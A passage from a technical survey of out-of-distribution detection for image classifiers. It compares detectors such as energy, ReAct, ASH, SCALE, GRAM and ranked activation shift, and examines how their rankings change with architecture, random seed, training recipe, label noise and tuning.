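A ranking can also change by chance, particularly when many detectors have similar results. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, therefore used statistical tests on ranks to compare scores. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a large pretrained ViT on the ID classes. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

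The OOD sets are grouped as near, mid or far by their distance from the ID images in the feature space of a separate CLIP model, so the groups differ from OpenOOD's. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, for example, house numbers are in the mid group, and textures and places are in the far group.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also use different measures. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, tracks errors as a system accepts more inputs, starting with those that score highest. It averages the error rate among the accepted inputs over all levels of coverage. AUGRC, a newer variant, averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Lower is better for both. In their OOD tests, they count accepting an OOD image as an error and leave out ID images that the network misclassified.

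The statistical comparison has three steps:

1. Rank all the scores separately in each test condition, such as one OOD set with one training method and one measure. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Using ranks prevents conditions with large numerical differences from dominating the result.
2. If they do differ, compare every pair of scores with Conover's test, using Holm's correction for the large number of comparisons.
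3. Link each pair that the test cannot distinguish, and find the largest groups in which every score is linked to every other. An algorithm by Bron and Kerbosch lists these groups, known as cliques.

Cliques can overlap. Suppose the test finds no significant difference between A and B or between B and C, but A is significantly better than C. The cliques are then {A, B} and {B, C}. The top clique contains both A and B, so it would be wrong to call A the sole winner. Cliques don't show how large the differences are, and a slightly different test could produce different cliques.

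On VGG-13, energy, the maximum logit and NNGuide were consistently in the top cliques for near-OOD images. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the image's similarity to its nearest training features, giving more weight to neighbours with high scores. NNGuide, fDBD and CTM led in the mid and far groups. fDBD measures the features' distance from the class boundaries relative to their distance from the average ID features. CTM takes the highest cosine between the features and a class's weights.

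CTM did less well on the ViT, where GradNorm and a kernel reconstruction error were the most consistent scores. The reconstruction error resembles ViM's residual but allows the usual features to lie on a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. ViM was often in the top cliques for near and far images but not for those in between. Scores based on probabilities, such as MSP and GEN, led on both networks in a different task, telling correct from incorrect answers on ID images.

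Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than how sophisticated the score is. Their results support the claim that the best score depends on the network, but don't show that architecture is the reason, because the two networks also differ in pretraining. They did not test ReAct, DICE, ASH, SCALE or the plain nearest-neighbour distance.

Their result for GradNorm shows how hard it is to generalise from one transformer. GradNorm computes the loss that would result if the correct answer were equal probabilities for all K classes, and measures the size of its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. Adding up the absolute values of that gradient gives

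Σᵢ |hᵢ| · Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|.

GradNorm's first factor is large when the features are strong, and its second is large when the classifier is confident. On OpenOOD's ImageNet ResNet-50, GradNorm has an AUROC of 83.34%. On the ViT-B/16, its AUROC is 40.76%, worse than chance, although MSP reaches 81.03%. The first factor is therefore probably larger for OOD images than for ID images on that ViT, which would outweigh the useful information in the second. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier used a different ViT with smaller ID datasets. They also improved GradNorm by first projecting the features onto the main directions of the predicted class, which may have reduced this problem.

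### Why activation shaping fails on newer networks

The largest reversals involve activation shaping, and part of the cause is known. A ResNet applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, before averaging its activations into features, so its features are never negative. Many newer networks don't have this step. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, and only two of them, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have features that are never negative.

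Most of the others use GELU or SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU that allow slightly negative values, down to about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. Features in standard ViTs and ConvNeXts can be much more negative, because these networks also apply layer normalisation before the last layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of an image's features, so they sum to zero until a learned scale and shift change them.

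The factor in ASH-S and SCALE, exp(s₁/s₂), compares the sum of all the features with the sum of the largest ones, so negative features distort it. Here are four images with the same two largest features:

| Features | s₁ | s₂ | s₁/s₂ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 7 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| 4, 3, −1, −1, −1 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 4, 3, −2, −3, −1 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 4, 3, −2, −3, −3 | −1 | 7 | −0.14 | 0.9 |

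The first two images have features of the same magnitudes, but the factor for the first is more than twice as large. In the last row, the total is negative, and the method shrinks the features it is supposed to amplify. When features can be negative, the ratio mostly measures how much the negative ones cancel the positive ones, and there is no reason to expect this cancellation to differ between ID and OOD images in the way SCALE relies on.

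Guglielmo and Masana tested the main shaping methods on five ImageNet networks, using energy as the final score. These are the mean FPR95 values, with each method at its best setting:

| Score | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 50.46 | 72.29 | 83.03 | 93.29 | 88.48 |
| ReAct | 42.46 | 49.01 | 69.45 | 64.06 | 66.15 |
| DICE | 54.07 | 91.33 | 93.86 | 95.30 | 65.23 |
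| ASH-P | 46.04 | 80.79 | 99.26 | 99.80 | 98.74 |
| ASH-B | 37.11 | 86.81 | 98.05 | 79.84 | 95.51 |
| ASH-S | 35.05 | 81.21 | 97.64 | 99.67 | 98.71 |
| SCALE | 34.02 | 79.70 | 84.32 | 76.53 | 89.52 |

All three versions of ASH outperform energy on the ResNet-50. On the other networks they do worse than energy, except for ASH-B on ConvNeXt-B. One of these figures is uncertain because the same paper's more detailed results give 78.59% for ASH on ConvNeXt-T without specifying the version.

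The broken ratio can't explain all of this. ASH-P only prunes and never computes the ratio, yet it fails as badly as ASH-S. Its AUROC on ConvNeXt-B is 16.89%, so it separates the two groups fairly well but in the wrong order. Pruning also causes a problem when features can be negative. A feature of −3 with a weight of −1 adds as much to a logit as a feature of 3 with a weight of 1, but ASH deletes the first and keeps the second because it treats the most negative features as the smallest. This explains why pruning loses information about the class, but not why the order reverses.

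DICE has a similar weakness. It ranks weights by their average contribution on ID images, and a feature that is +2 for half the images and −2 for the other half averages zero. DICE may then discard that feature's weights even if the feature separates the classes well. DICE is worse than plain energy on three of the four newer networks, but it lowers FPR95 by 23 points on the ViT, so negative features don't always make it perform poorly.

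ReAct is the only method in the table that improves on energy on every network, by 8 to 29 points. Clipping from above still works when some features are negative, but it leaves large negative values unchanged. A feature of −6, for example, still adds 6 to the logit of any class that gives it a weight of −1. The gains are large partly because energy performs poorly on these networks. On the ViT, energy with ReAct still has a slightly higher FPR95 than MSP, which has 63.75%.

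### Ranked activation shift

Guglielmo and Masana designed a method that works whatever the sign of the features. Ranked activation shift (RAS) gives every image the same set of feature values and keeps only their order:

1. Sort the features of each ID training image from smallest to largest.
2. Average the sorted lists position by position. The result is a reference profile, whose first entry is the average smallest feature and whose last entry is the average largest.
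3. For a new image, replace its smallest feature with the first entry of the profile, its second smallest with the second entry, and so on, leaving each feature in its original place.
4. Compute the logits from the new values and take their energy.

Suppose the reference profile is (0.7, 0.9, 1.2) and a classifier has one class with weights (0.5, 2, 0.5).

| | OOD image | ID image |
|---|---|---|
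| Features | 0.5, 0.8, 6.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 |
| Original score | 4.85 | 3.05 |
| Features after RAS | 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.9, 1.2, 0.7 |
| Score after RAS | 2.75 | 3.20 |

The OOD image loses the benefit of its extreme third feature. The ID image now scores higher because its strongest feature is the one that matters most to the class. If all the weights were equal, the two images would score the same, since their features now have the same sum. RAS therefore ignores how strong or even the activations are and relies only on which features are strongest. An image whose features are almost equal also gets the full profile, so tiny differences between them can determine its score.

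RAS needs no class labels and has no setting to tune. It needs only a small number of ID images to improve on energy, and they need not come from the training set. It adds about 6% to the computing time. Classifying from the shifted features lowers accuracy only slightly, from 76.17% to 76.04% on the ResNet-50. Using a separate profile for each class did not improve results on ImageNet.

Its results vary much less between networks than those of the earlier methods. The table also includes the version of AdaSCALE that did better on the ResNet-50.

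| | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, FPR95 | 40.92 | 46.87 | 46.28 | 45.29 | 55.19 |
| AdaSCALE, FPR95 | 29.95 | 50.40 | 50.71 | 47.18 | 56.73 |
| RAS, AUROC | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |
| AdaSCALE, AUROC | 91.62 | 84.62 | 84.32 | 85.79 | 82.43 |

On the four newer networks, RAS has a lower FPR95 than any of the methods in the previous table, by 19 points on ConvNeXt-B. On the ResNet-50, it is behind SCALE, ASH-S and ASH-B. This is consistent with its design, since RAS discards the evenness that SCALE uses on a ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS beats the earlier shaping methods in every test except the ResNet-50 one. This is true for FPR95, but RAS also has a slightly lower AUROC than ReAct on EfficientNet-B0 and a lower AUROC than ASH-S and SCALE on the 200-class subset of ImageNet.

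AdaSCALE's results make it harder to credit the improvement to sorting alone. AdaSCALE also rescales the features, yet it has a higher AUROC than RAS on all five networks and comes within five points of RAS on FPR95 on the newer ones. Rescaling can evidently work on networks with negative features. However, RAS avoids AdaSCALE's extra backward pass.

RAS improves detection mainly by making the scores less variable. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the gap between the average energy scores of ID and OOD images shrinks from 4.85 to 4.39. But the standard deviation falls from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID scores and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD scores, so the two groups overlap less.

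Guglielmo and Masana also tried moving features in only one direction. On ImageNet, lowering features above the profile, much as ReAct does, added 2.01 points to mean AUROC. Raising those below it added 2.17 points, and the full method, which does both, added 2.86. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone added 1.53 points and the full method only 0.20.

The sorted profiles cast doubt on how widely ReAct's explanation applies. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the strongest features are higher for OOD images than for ID images, as ReAct assumes. They are lower on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class subset of ImageNet, all tested with a ResNet-18. The subset and full ImageNet use the same five OOD sets, so the OOD images can't explain the difference between them. Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the pattern depends more on the model than on the data. However, the two ImageNet tests also differ in the number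 of ID classes, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Combining RAS with other scores gave mixed results. RAS replaces the features with reference values, which makes all feature vectors the same length and so has some of the effect of the normalisation used with Mahalanobis distance. On a SwinV2, Mahalanobis with RAS had an FPR95 of 37.6%, compared with 38.9% after ordinary normalisation and 52.4% without either. With ViM on the ImageNet ResNet-50, however, RAS raised FPR95 from 43.04% to 45.13% and lowered AUROC from 84.29% to 82.47%. This contradicts the paper's claim that RAS "guarantees" an improvement with any scoring method.

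On the ViT-B/16, RAS also does worse than several scores that don't start from energy. Its FPR95 is 55.19%, compared with 43.40% for relative Mahalanobis, 44.43% for Mahalanobis, 47.00% for ViM and 47.35% for nearest neighbours. Even GEN, which needs only the softmax probabilities, reaches 47.65%. RAS recovers much of the performance that energy loses on this network, but a different score would be a better choice there.

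## How rankings change with the way the network is trained

The same detector can perform very differently on two classifiers that have the same architecture, training set and accuracy. The smallest change that can cause this is a different random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

### The random seed

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a deep ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. Its accuracy hardly varied, averaging 92.73% with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. (Their text gives 0.31, which their table lists for a different network.) They compared seven scores, three based on the classifier's outputs and four on its features. The feature-based scores include two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how isolated an image's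 features are with how isolated those of its nearest neighbours are.

The table gives each score's mean AUROC over the ten runs, the gap between its best and worst runs, and its ranks among the seven scores.

| Score | SVHN: mean | Gap | Places | CIFAR-100: mean | Gap | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.77 | 3.28 | 1–3 | 85.87 | 1.34 | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.35 | 4.76 | 1–5 | 87.74 | 1.28 | 2 |
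| Energy | 84.27 | 4.77 | 2–6 | 87.77 | 1.29 | 1 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 82.96 | 27.81 | 1–4 | 60.15 | 13.09 | 4–6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30 | 23.01 | 4–7 | 63.94 | 21.53 | 4–6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.84 | 50.02 | 1–7 | 64.27 | 24.13 | 4–7 |
| LOF, cosine | 70.80 | 22.39 | 6–7 | 57.76 | 9.07 | 4–7 |

With house numbers from SVHN as the OOD set, the nearest-neighbour score came first with one seed and last with another, and its AUROC varied by 50 points. Szyc and colleagues conclude that someone who saw the results for each seed could get almost any ranking by choosing among them. That conclusion is too strong for the harder OOD set, CIFAR-100, where energy came first, the maximum logit second and MSP third in all ten runs. The same three scores also took the top three places in every run with a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set.

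### Stopping time, data split and network version

Szyc and colleagues changed several other details that papers often leave out. They saved each network after every epoch and tested the scores on each saved version. Late in training, accuracy was nearly constant. With the other CIFAR dataset as the OOD set, AUROC was also fairly steady and the ranking held. With SVHN, AUROC fluctuated enough to reorder the scores, so stopping a few epochs earlier or later could change which one ranks first.

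They also merged CIFAR's training and test images and randomly split them again ten times in the original proportions. Across these splits, the MobileNet's accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point, but the AUROC of every score on SVHN varied by more than 10 points.

Networks called "ResNet" can differ, because the original design suits larger images and programmers adapt it to CIFAR in different ways. Three publicly available versions had accuracies of 94.50%, 93.64% and 92.91%. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the maximum logit had AUROCs of 88.99%, 80.05% and 70.13% on these versions, while nearest neighbours had 92.54%, 93.61% and 88.94%.

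AUROC varied by only about one point across 100 random draws of 10,000 images from the OOD set, so sampling of the test images can't explain the larger swings.

### Augmentation on CIFAR-10

Augmentation means altering the training images, for instance by shifting or recolouring them, so that the network sees more variety. Unlike the seed, it also changes accuracy considerably. These are AUROC values for the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as the OOD set:

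| Augmentation | ID accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.64 | 79.25 | 80.10 | 74.15 | 78.88 |
| Shifts, rotations and similar | 94.76 | 90.49 | 91.97 | 91.01 | 92.65 |
| Blanking out patches | 89.27 | 85.59 | 87.74 | 60.26 | 61.16 |
| Changing colours | 87.98 | 83.93 | 83.98 | 75.89 | 88.23 |
| Cropping and padding | 94.01 | 90.98 | 93.45 | 88.39 | 91.52 |
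| MixUp | 89.41 | 88.62 | 29.08 | 89.25 | 84.39 |

The last row shows a network trained with MixUp, which blends two training images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion. MSP still works well after this training, but energy falls far below chance.

The relation between the two scores explains how this can happen. Since log MSP = z_max + E, the negative energy is

−E(x) = z_max − log MSP(x).

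On the MixUp network, the maximum logit, z_max, had an AUROC of 51.27%, so it carried almost no information. MSP was lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, which helps MSP detect the house numbers but also makes their −log MSP higher. Energy adds −log MSP to z_max, so it ranks the house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

### What could explain the instability

Szyc and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of score rely on different information from the network. A classifier only has to learn boundaries between classes, and retraining reproduces its decisions reliably. Feature-based detectors have to estimate where each class lies in a space of about 2,000 dimensions from about 5,000 images per class, and estimates from so few samples in so many dimensions are unstable.

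This fits the first table better than it fits their other results. When they changed the MobileNet's data split and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, MSP varied by 18.1 points and nearest neighbours by only 5.1. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort news articles into three subjects, with science and technology articles as outliers. Over eight seeds, MSP varied by 35.7 points and nearest neighbours by 14.8. Every seed also uses the same number of training images, so any differences between runs must begin in the features.

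How unfamiliar the OOD images are probably matters too. In the two image tests with different seeds, the standard deviation of each output-based score was 2.6 to 12 times as large on SVHN as on the other CIFAR dataset. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of photographs of objects, and training constrains a network's response to these much more than its response to the house numbers in SVHN. The response to house numbers can therefore vary more between runs.

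The 50-point range is probably near the worst case, because Szyc and colleagues' seed experiment used a network on which nearest-neighbour distance worked unusually badly. The score averaged 64.27% on CIFAR-100 images in that experiment, but it reached at least 86% on all three ResNet versions in their own comparison. Zhang and colleagues got 90.64% with it on a near-OOD group that includes CIFAR-100.

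Averaging over runs also helps, but the number of runs needed depends on the score. On SVHN, MSP has a standard deviation of 1.09 points, so the mean of three runs has a standard error of 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect a lead of a few points. The nearest-neighbour score has a standard deviation of 14.89 points, so the standard error is still 8.6 points after three runs, too large to reliably detect such a lead.

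These image tests used 32-by-32-pixel pictures and did not include any of the activation-shaping methods, so they do not show how much the rankings of ReAct, ASH and SCALE on ImageNet depend on training.

### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

Krumpl and colleagues addressed this with a much larger study. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, retuning the detectors' settings every time, on eight OOD test sets: OpenOOD's five near and far sets for ImageNet, the two "extreme" sets of digits and clothing, and one set of synthetic images.

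The recipes fall into six groups. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible. In the self-supervised and contrastive group, the network learns features by comparing images before it learns to classify. The "improved" recipes combine longer training with several kinds of augmentation and regularisation to maximise accuracy. One remaining network has random filters that stay fixed during training.

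The table summarises the results for all 56 networks. Each network's AUROC is its average over all 21 detectors and eight test sets.

| Training | Networks | ID accuracy | Range of AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.19 | 89.07 | 89.1 |
| Augmentation | 22 | 60.22–78.62 | 79.65–89.72 | 87.4 |
| Self-supervised or contrastive | 7 | 68.99–77.37 | 79.02–87.99 | 84.8 |
| Adversarial | 15 | 54.55–75.90 | 70.62–88.90 | 84.4 |
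| Improved recipes | 10 | 77.45–80.92 | 74.33–86.74 | 81.7 |
| Fixed random filters | 1 | 74.87 | 79.83 | 79.8 |

Only two networks, trained with the augmentation methods AugMix and AutoAugment, have a higher average than the ordinary network. The networks trained with the ten improved recipes all have a lower average, even though they are more accurate classifiers.

Krumpl and colleagues tested only one network per training recipe, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the variation. One comparison suggests that these differences have little effect on mean AUROC. The adversarial group includes a network trained with alterations of size zero, which is equivalent to a second ordinary training run, and its mean AUROC is 88.90%, compared with 89.07% for the ordinary network. Individual detectors may vary more than this, because gains for some can cancel losses for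 others in the average.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Researchers have often assumed that more accurate classifiers are better at out-of-distribution detection. Krumpl and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Vaze and colleagues and by Galil and colleagues, that found this pattern. Both studies compared different architectures and used only a few detectors, so they could not isolate the effect of training.

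With the architecture fixed, detection first rises with accuracy and then falls slightly. Among networks up to the accuracy of the ordinary network, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is moderate, at 0.38. Among more accurate networks it is close to zero, at −0.082, and over all the networks it is 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues report very small p-values for all three, but with thousands of individual results even a negligible correlation can be statistically significant.

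The decline is clearer in the averages for whole networks. Among the 27 networks at least as accurate as the ordinary one, the rank correlation between accuracy and mean AUROC is about −0.58. It weakens to about −0.14 without the ten improved recipes, so the decline comes mainly from those recipes, and accuracy may not be the cause. Two of them, A1 and A1h from the timm software library, have nearly equal accuracies (80.14% and 80.15%) but mean AUROCs of 84.65% and 75.69%.

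The rise at lower accuracies also depends on one group, the adversarially trained networks. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 among them and no significant correlation within the augmentation, self-supervised or improved groups. One network trained only on restyled pictures classifies just 60.22% of ImageNet images correctly, yet its mean AUROC of 84.65% equals or exceeds that of nine of the ten improved recipes.

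Calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, does not predict detection performance much better. Calibration error has an overall rank correlation of −0.17 with AUROC, and most of that correlation again comes from adversarial training.

As accuracy rises to the ordinary level, MSP and GEN improve the most, and nearest neighbours improves less. Above that level, ReAct and SCALE get much worse, while GEN barely declines.

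### Separating the detector from the network

Krumpl and colleagues compared detectors with an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in the results into parts due to each factor and to combinations of factors. If some detectors were simply better than others, the choice of detector would explain much of that variation.

A small example shows what a combination means here. Suppose two detectors have these AUROC values on two networks:

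| | Network A | Network B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Detector 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Mean | 85 | 75 | 80 |

The squared differences from the overall mean of 80 add up to 200. The network averages, 85 and 75, each differ from 80 by 5, which accounts for 4 × 25 = 100 of this total across the four results. The detector averages are equal, so they account for none of it. The remaining 100 is the interaction between network and detector. Detector 1 does better on network A and detector 2 does better on network B, so the choice of detector matters on each network even though neither is better overall.

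For the real results, the shares are as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| OOD category (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.2% |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Interaction of all three factors | 8.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Interaction of detector and OOD category | 5.3% |
| Interaction of network and OOD category | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

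The category of OOD images explains the most variation in results because near-OOD images are hard for every detector. The fit between a detector and a particular network explains three times as much variation as the detector's average performance.

Leaving out the near-OOD sets raises the interaction of network and detector to 33.4%, or 33.9% in the supplementary table. Krumpl and colleagues argue that the near-OOD sets had masked this interaction because every detector does poorly on them. But most of the increase arises because the category's own share drops to about 7% without those sets, which raises the other shares. As a share of everything except the category effect, the interaction rises only from 32% to 36%.

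The shares also depend on the choice of networks. They would change without the networks given the strongest adversarial training, which produces classifiers that few people would use. Still, the interaction's share stays above 16% whichever category Krumpl and colleagues leave out.

Results on the extreme and synthetic images, which look easiest to a person, often vary the most between training recipes. Similarly, Szyc and colleagues found that results were less stable on house numbers than on CIFAR images.

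### Mean ranks

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors by average AUROC on each of the 56 networks, then averaged each detector's ranks to see which detectors hold up across training recipes. A detector with no advantage would have a mean rank of 11. SCALE came first with a mean rank of 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses many layers of the network, had a mean rank of 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). NNGuide, ASH and fDBD were also near the top, and MSP was among the lower-ranked detectors.

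SCALE's lead over GRAM is uncertain because their intervals overlap. SCALE's rank also varies more between networks, and it can be the best detector on one and mediocre on another. If Krumpl and colleagues calculated the intervals in the usual way, the standard deviation of the rank is about four places for SCALE and between two and three for GRAM.

The mix of networks may also favour SCALE. Five of the adversarially trained networks used such small alterations, or none, that their mean AUROC is within one point of the ordinary network's. A detector that does well on the ordinary network is therefore rewarded several times. SCALE, ASH and ReAct do best, or nearly best, on that network, which Krumpl and colleagues see as a sign that these methods are over-specialised to ordinary training. Their designers probably used ordinary training when developing them.

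### GRAM and fDBD

Sastry and Oore introduced GRAM, which checks whether the channels in each layer are active together in the usual way. It works in three steps:

1. For every pair of channels in a layer, multiply their activations at each position in the image and add up the products. The results form a table called a Gram matrix. GRAM also uses higher powers of the activations.
2. Record the range of each entry for the ID images of every class.
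3. For a new image, measure how far its entries fall outside the ranges for the predicted class, and combine these deviations over the layers.

Suppose one channel has activations (2, 0, 1, 0) at four positions and another has (1, 0, 2, 0). Their Gram matrix entry is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. If the second channel were instead active at the other two positions, (0, 1, 0, 2), the entry would be zero. The second channel's average activation is 0.75 in both cases, so a score based on averaged features would not change.

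fDBD starts from the last layer's class boundaries. The boundary between the top class and class k consists of the points where their logits are equal, and the distance to it is (z_top − z_k) / ‖w_top − w_k‖. fDBD averages this distance over all the other classes and divides by the distance between the image's features and the average ID features.

The fox photograph from the first toy example has features (3, 1), which are 3 units from the cat–dog boundary and 4/√8 = 1.41 from the cat–truck boundary, an average of 2.21. If the average ID features are (1, 1), the photograph's features are 2 units from them, and dividing the average distance to the boundaries by 2 gives a score of 1.10. A higher score means more ID-like.

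GRAM's AUROC averaged 1.74% lower under the other training recipes than on the ordinary network, with a standard deviation of 3.24. For fDBD the average loss was 2.17%, with a standard deviation of 2.38. Krumpl and colleagues say the losses are small because neither detector depends much on the size of the activations. If a recipe halves every feature, both distances in fDBD halve and the score stays the same, apart from the effect of the last layer's constants. GRAM recomputes its ranges for each network. It also uses the early layers, which may be why it performs well on simple artificial images.

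### How MixUp and CutMix change the activations

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label between the two classes by area. The most accurate of the 56 networks was trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, which combines MixUp and CutMix with stronger augmentation, weight averaging during training, and label smoothing. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value. All of these techniques discourage very confident answers.

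Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of these three networks with those of the ordinarily trained network. The lengths and variances below are relative to that network. The FPR95 values for the maximum logit are for iNaturalist, and those for ReAct appear to be too.

| | Ordinary | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 76.19 | 77.55 | 78.62 | 80.92 |
| Average length of the feature vector | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
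| Total variance of the features | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| FPR95, maximum logit | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| FPR95, ReAct | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |

Accuracy rises from left to right, while the features shrink and detection gets much worse. The share of activations close to zero also grows, reaching about 100 times its ordinary value with TorchVision 2.

The training recipes must also change the pattern of the activations, making ID and OOD images look more alike, because shrinking alone can't explain the worse detection. If every feature and logit were a third as large, the maximum logit would rank images in the same order, ReAct's percentile threshold would shrink with the activations, and SCALE's ratio of two sums would stay the same.

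Krumpl and colleagues argue that ReAct performs worse because it relies on activations being steady on ID images and erratic on OOD images, a difference that gradually disappears. Their figures support this most clearly for TorchVision 2, where ReAct does 11 points worse than the maximum logit. With MixUp and CutMix, ReAct still outperforms the maximum logit by 17 and 12 points, close to its 14-point advantage with ordinary training. Clipping seems to help those two networks as much as before, and ReAct performs worse on them mostly because the logits it starts with are poorer.

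They give no separate SCALE results for these recipes, but its formula suggests that it could work less well when many features are close to zero. In the earlier example, the features (4, 3, 1, 1, 1) gave a factor of 4.2. If the three smallest were zero, the factor would fall to e, or 2.7, because the largest features would make up the whole sum. As more features approach zero, the ratio of the two sums approaches 1 for every image, ID or OOD, and SCALE loses the information it adds to energy.

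Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. Nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM still performed fairly well on them, but the performance of the activation-shaping methods again dropped a lot.

### Wrong labels in the training data

All the recipes so far assume correct labels, but real datasets often contain mistakes. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 post-hoc detectors on classifiers trained with wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with fine and with broad classes, and a set of clothing pictures from shopping websites. Some wrong labels were real mistakes from crowd workers or automatic collection, and others were artificial, including one type that assigned wrong classes at random. The 396 classifiers covered 22 sets of labels, each with three architectures, three seeds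 and two stopping points.

Even 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 lowered the median AUROC by more than five points. The ranking changed as well. These are some of the results for CIFAR-100 with fine classes, where each figure comes from the best combination of architecture, seed and stopping point:

| Score | Correct labels | 40% wrong, human mistakes | 40% wrong, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 83.76 | 73.57 | 67.55 |
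| Nearest neighbours | 83.29 | 75.67 | 71.35 |
| GRAM | 82.93 | 76.31 | 82.64 |
| Energy | 81.41 | 73.65 | 67.42 |
| ViM | 81.37 | 75.31 | 73.94 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.10 | 74.96 | 73.49 |
| MSP | 79.85 | 70.92 | 66.92 |

ReAct led when the training labels were correct, but all seven scores were within four points of one another. When the labels had random errors, GRAM led ReAct by 15 points. GRAM, Mahalanobis and ViM did best across all the datasets. Random label errors hurt most detectors more than human errors did, probably because human errors cluster in ambiguous images. A network can learn to assign low confidence to those images and high confidence to the rest.

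The study also explains why accuracy predicts detection for some scores. An AUROC over all ID images is a weighted average of two others:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong),

where a is the classifier's accuracy, and the two terms compare OOD images with correctly and wrongly classified ID images. Krumpl and colleagues measured both on their ImageNet networks:

| Score | Correct ID images against OOD | Wrong ID images against OOD |
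|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 |

With these values, MSP's AUROC would be 89.6% at 95% accuracy and 79.2% at 50% accuracy, without any change in how well it handles either group. GRAM would stay at 89.7%. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' tests, MSP's median AUROC for wrongly classified images was only about 50%, however accurate the classifier was. A more accurate classifier therefore improves MSP mainly by misclassifying fewer images, and MSP remains just as likely to confuse the remaining misclassified images with OOD images.

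Nearly all the detectors did better when training stopped at the best validation accuracy than when it continued for the full schedule, which gives a network time to memorise wrong labels. In ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to recognise bird species or aircraft models, random errors in 10% or 20% of the labels also lowered detection of unseen species and aircraft models.

However, GRAM's advantage depends on the architecture. It did best on a ResNet-18, but often did worse than chance on a small transformer and on MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention. This contrasts with its good results on Krumpl and colleagues' four vision transformers, which were larger and trained on ImageNet.

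The good results for feature-based scores can also be consistent with Szyc and colleagues' finding that these scores vary most between seeds, because the table above shows only the best of several seeds and hides how bad the others were. When labels are unreliable, a feature-based score can have the highest best-case performance but may still perform poorly for someone who trains only one network.

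## Tuning and choosing a detector without examples of the outliers

Most of the detectors described so far have at least one setting, such as ReAct's clipping percentile, that someone must choose before using them. Nobody yet has examples of the outliers that will appear once the system is in use, so nobody can choose the setting by trying several values on those outliers and keeping the best one.

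### What has to be set

Krumpl and colleagues searched these values for each of their 56 networks:

| Detector | Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | k, the neighbour whose distance is the score | 5, from 50 to 1,000 |
| ReAct | Percentile of ID activations at which features are clipped | 6, from 70 to 99 |
| DICE | Percentage of last-layer weights removed | 5, from 10 to 90 |
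| ASH, SCALE | Percentile of the image's own features that separates small from large | 7, from 65 to 95 |
| GEN | Exponent γ and number of classes | 42 combinations |
| ViM | Dimension D of the principal subspace | Not varied |
| MSP, energy, Mahalanobis | None | – |

Tuning doesn't help all detectors equally. Researchers try one configuration of MSP, seven of SCALE and 42 of GEN. The more configurations they try, the more closely the best one can fit the peculiarities of the tuning outliers. This improves the test results if the test outliers are similar to the tuning outliers and can worsen them if they are not. Ranked activation shift avoids this problem because it has no setting to tune.

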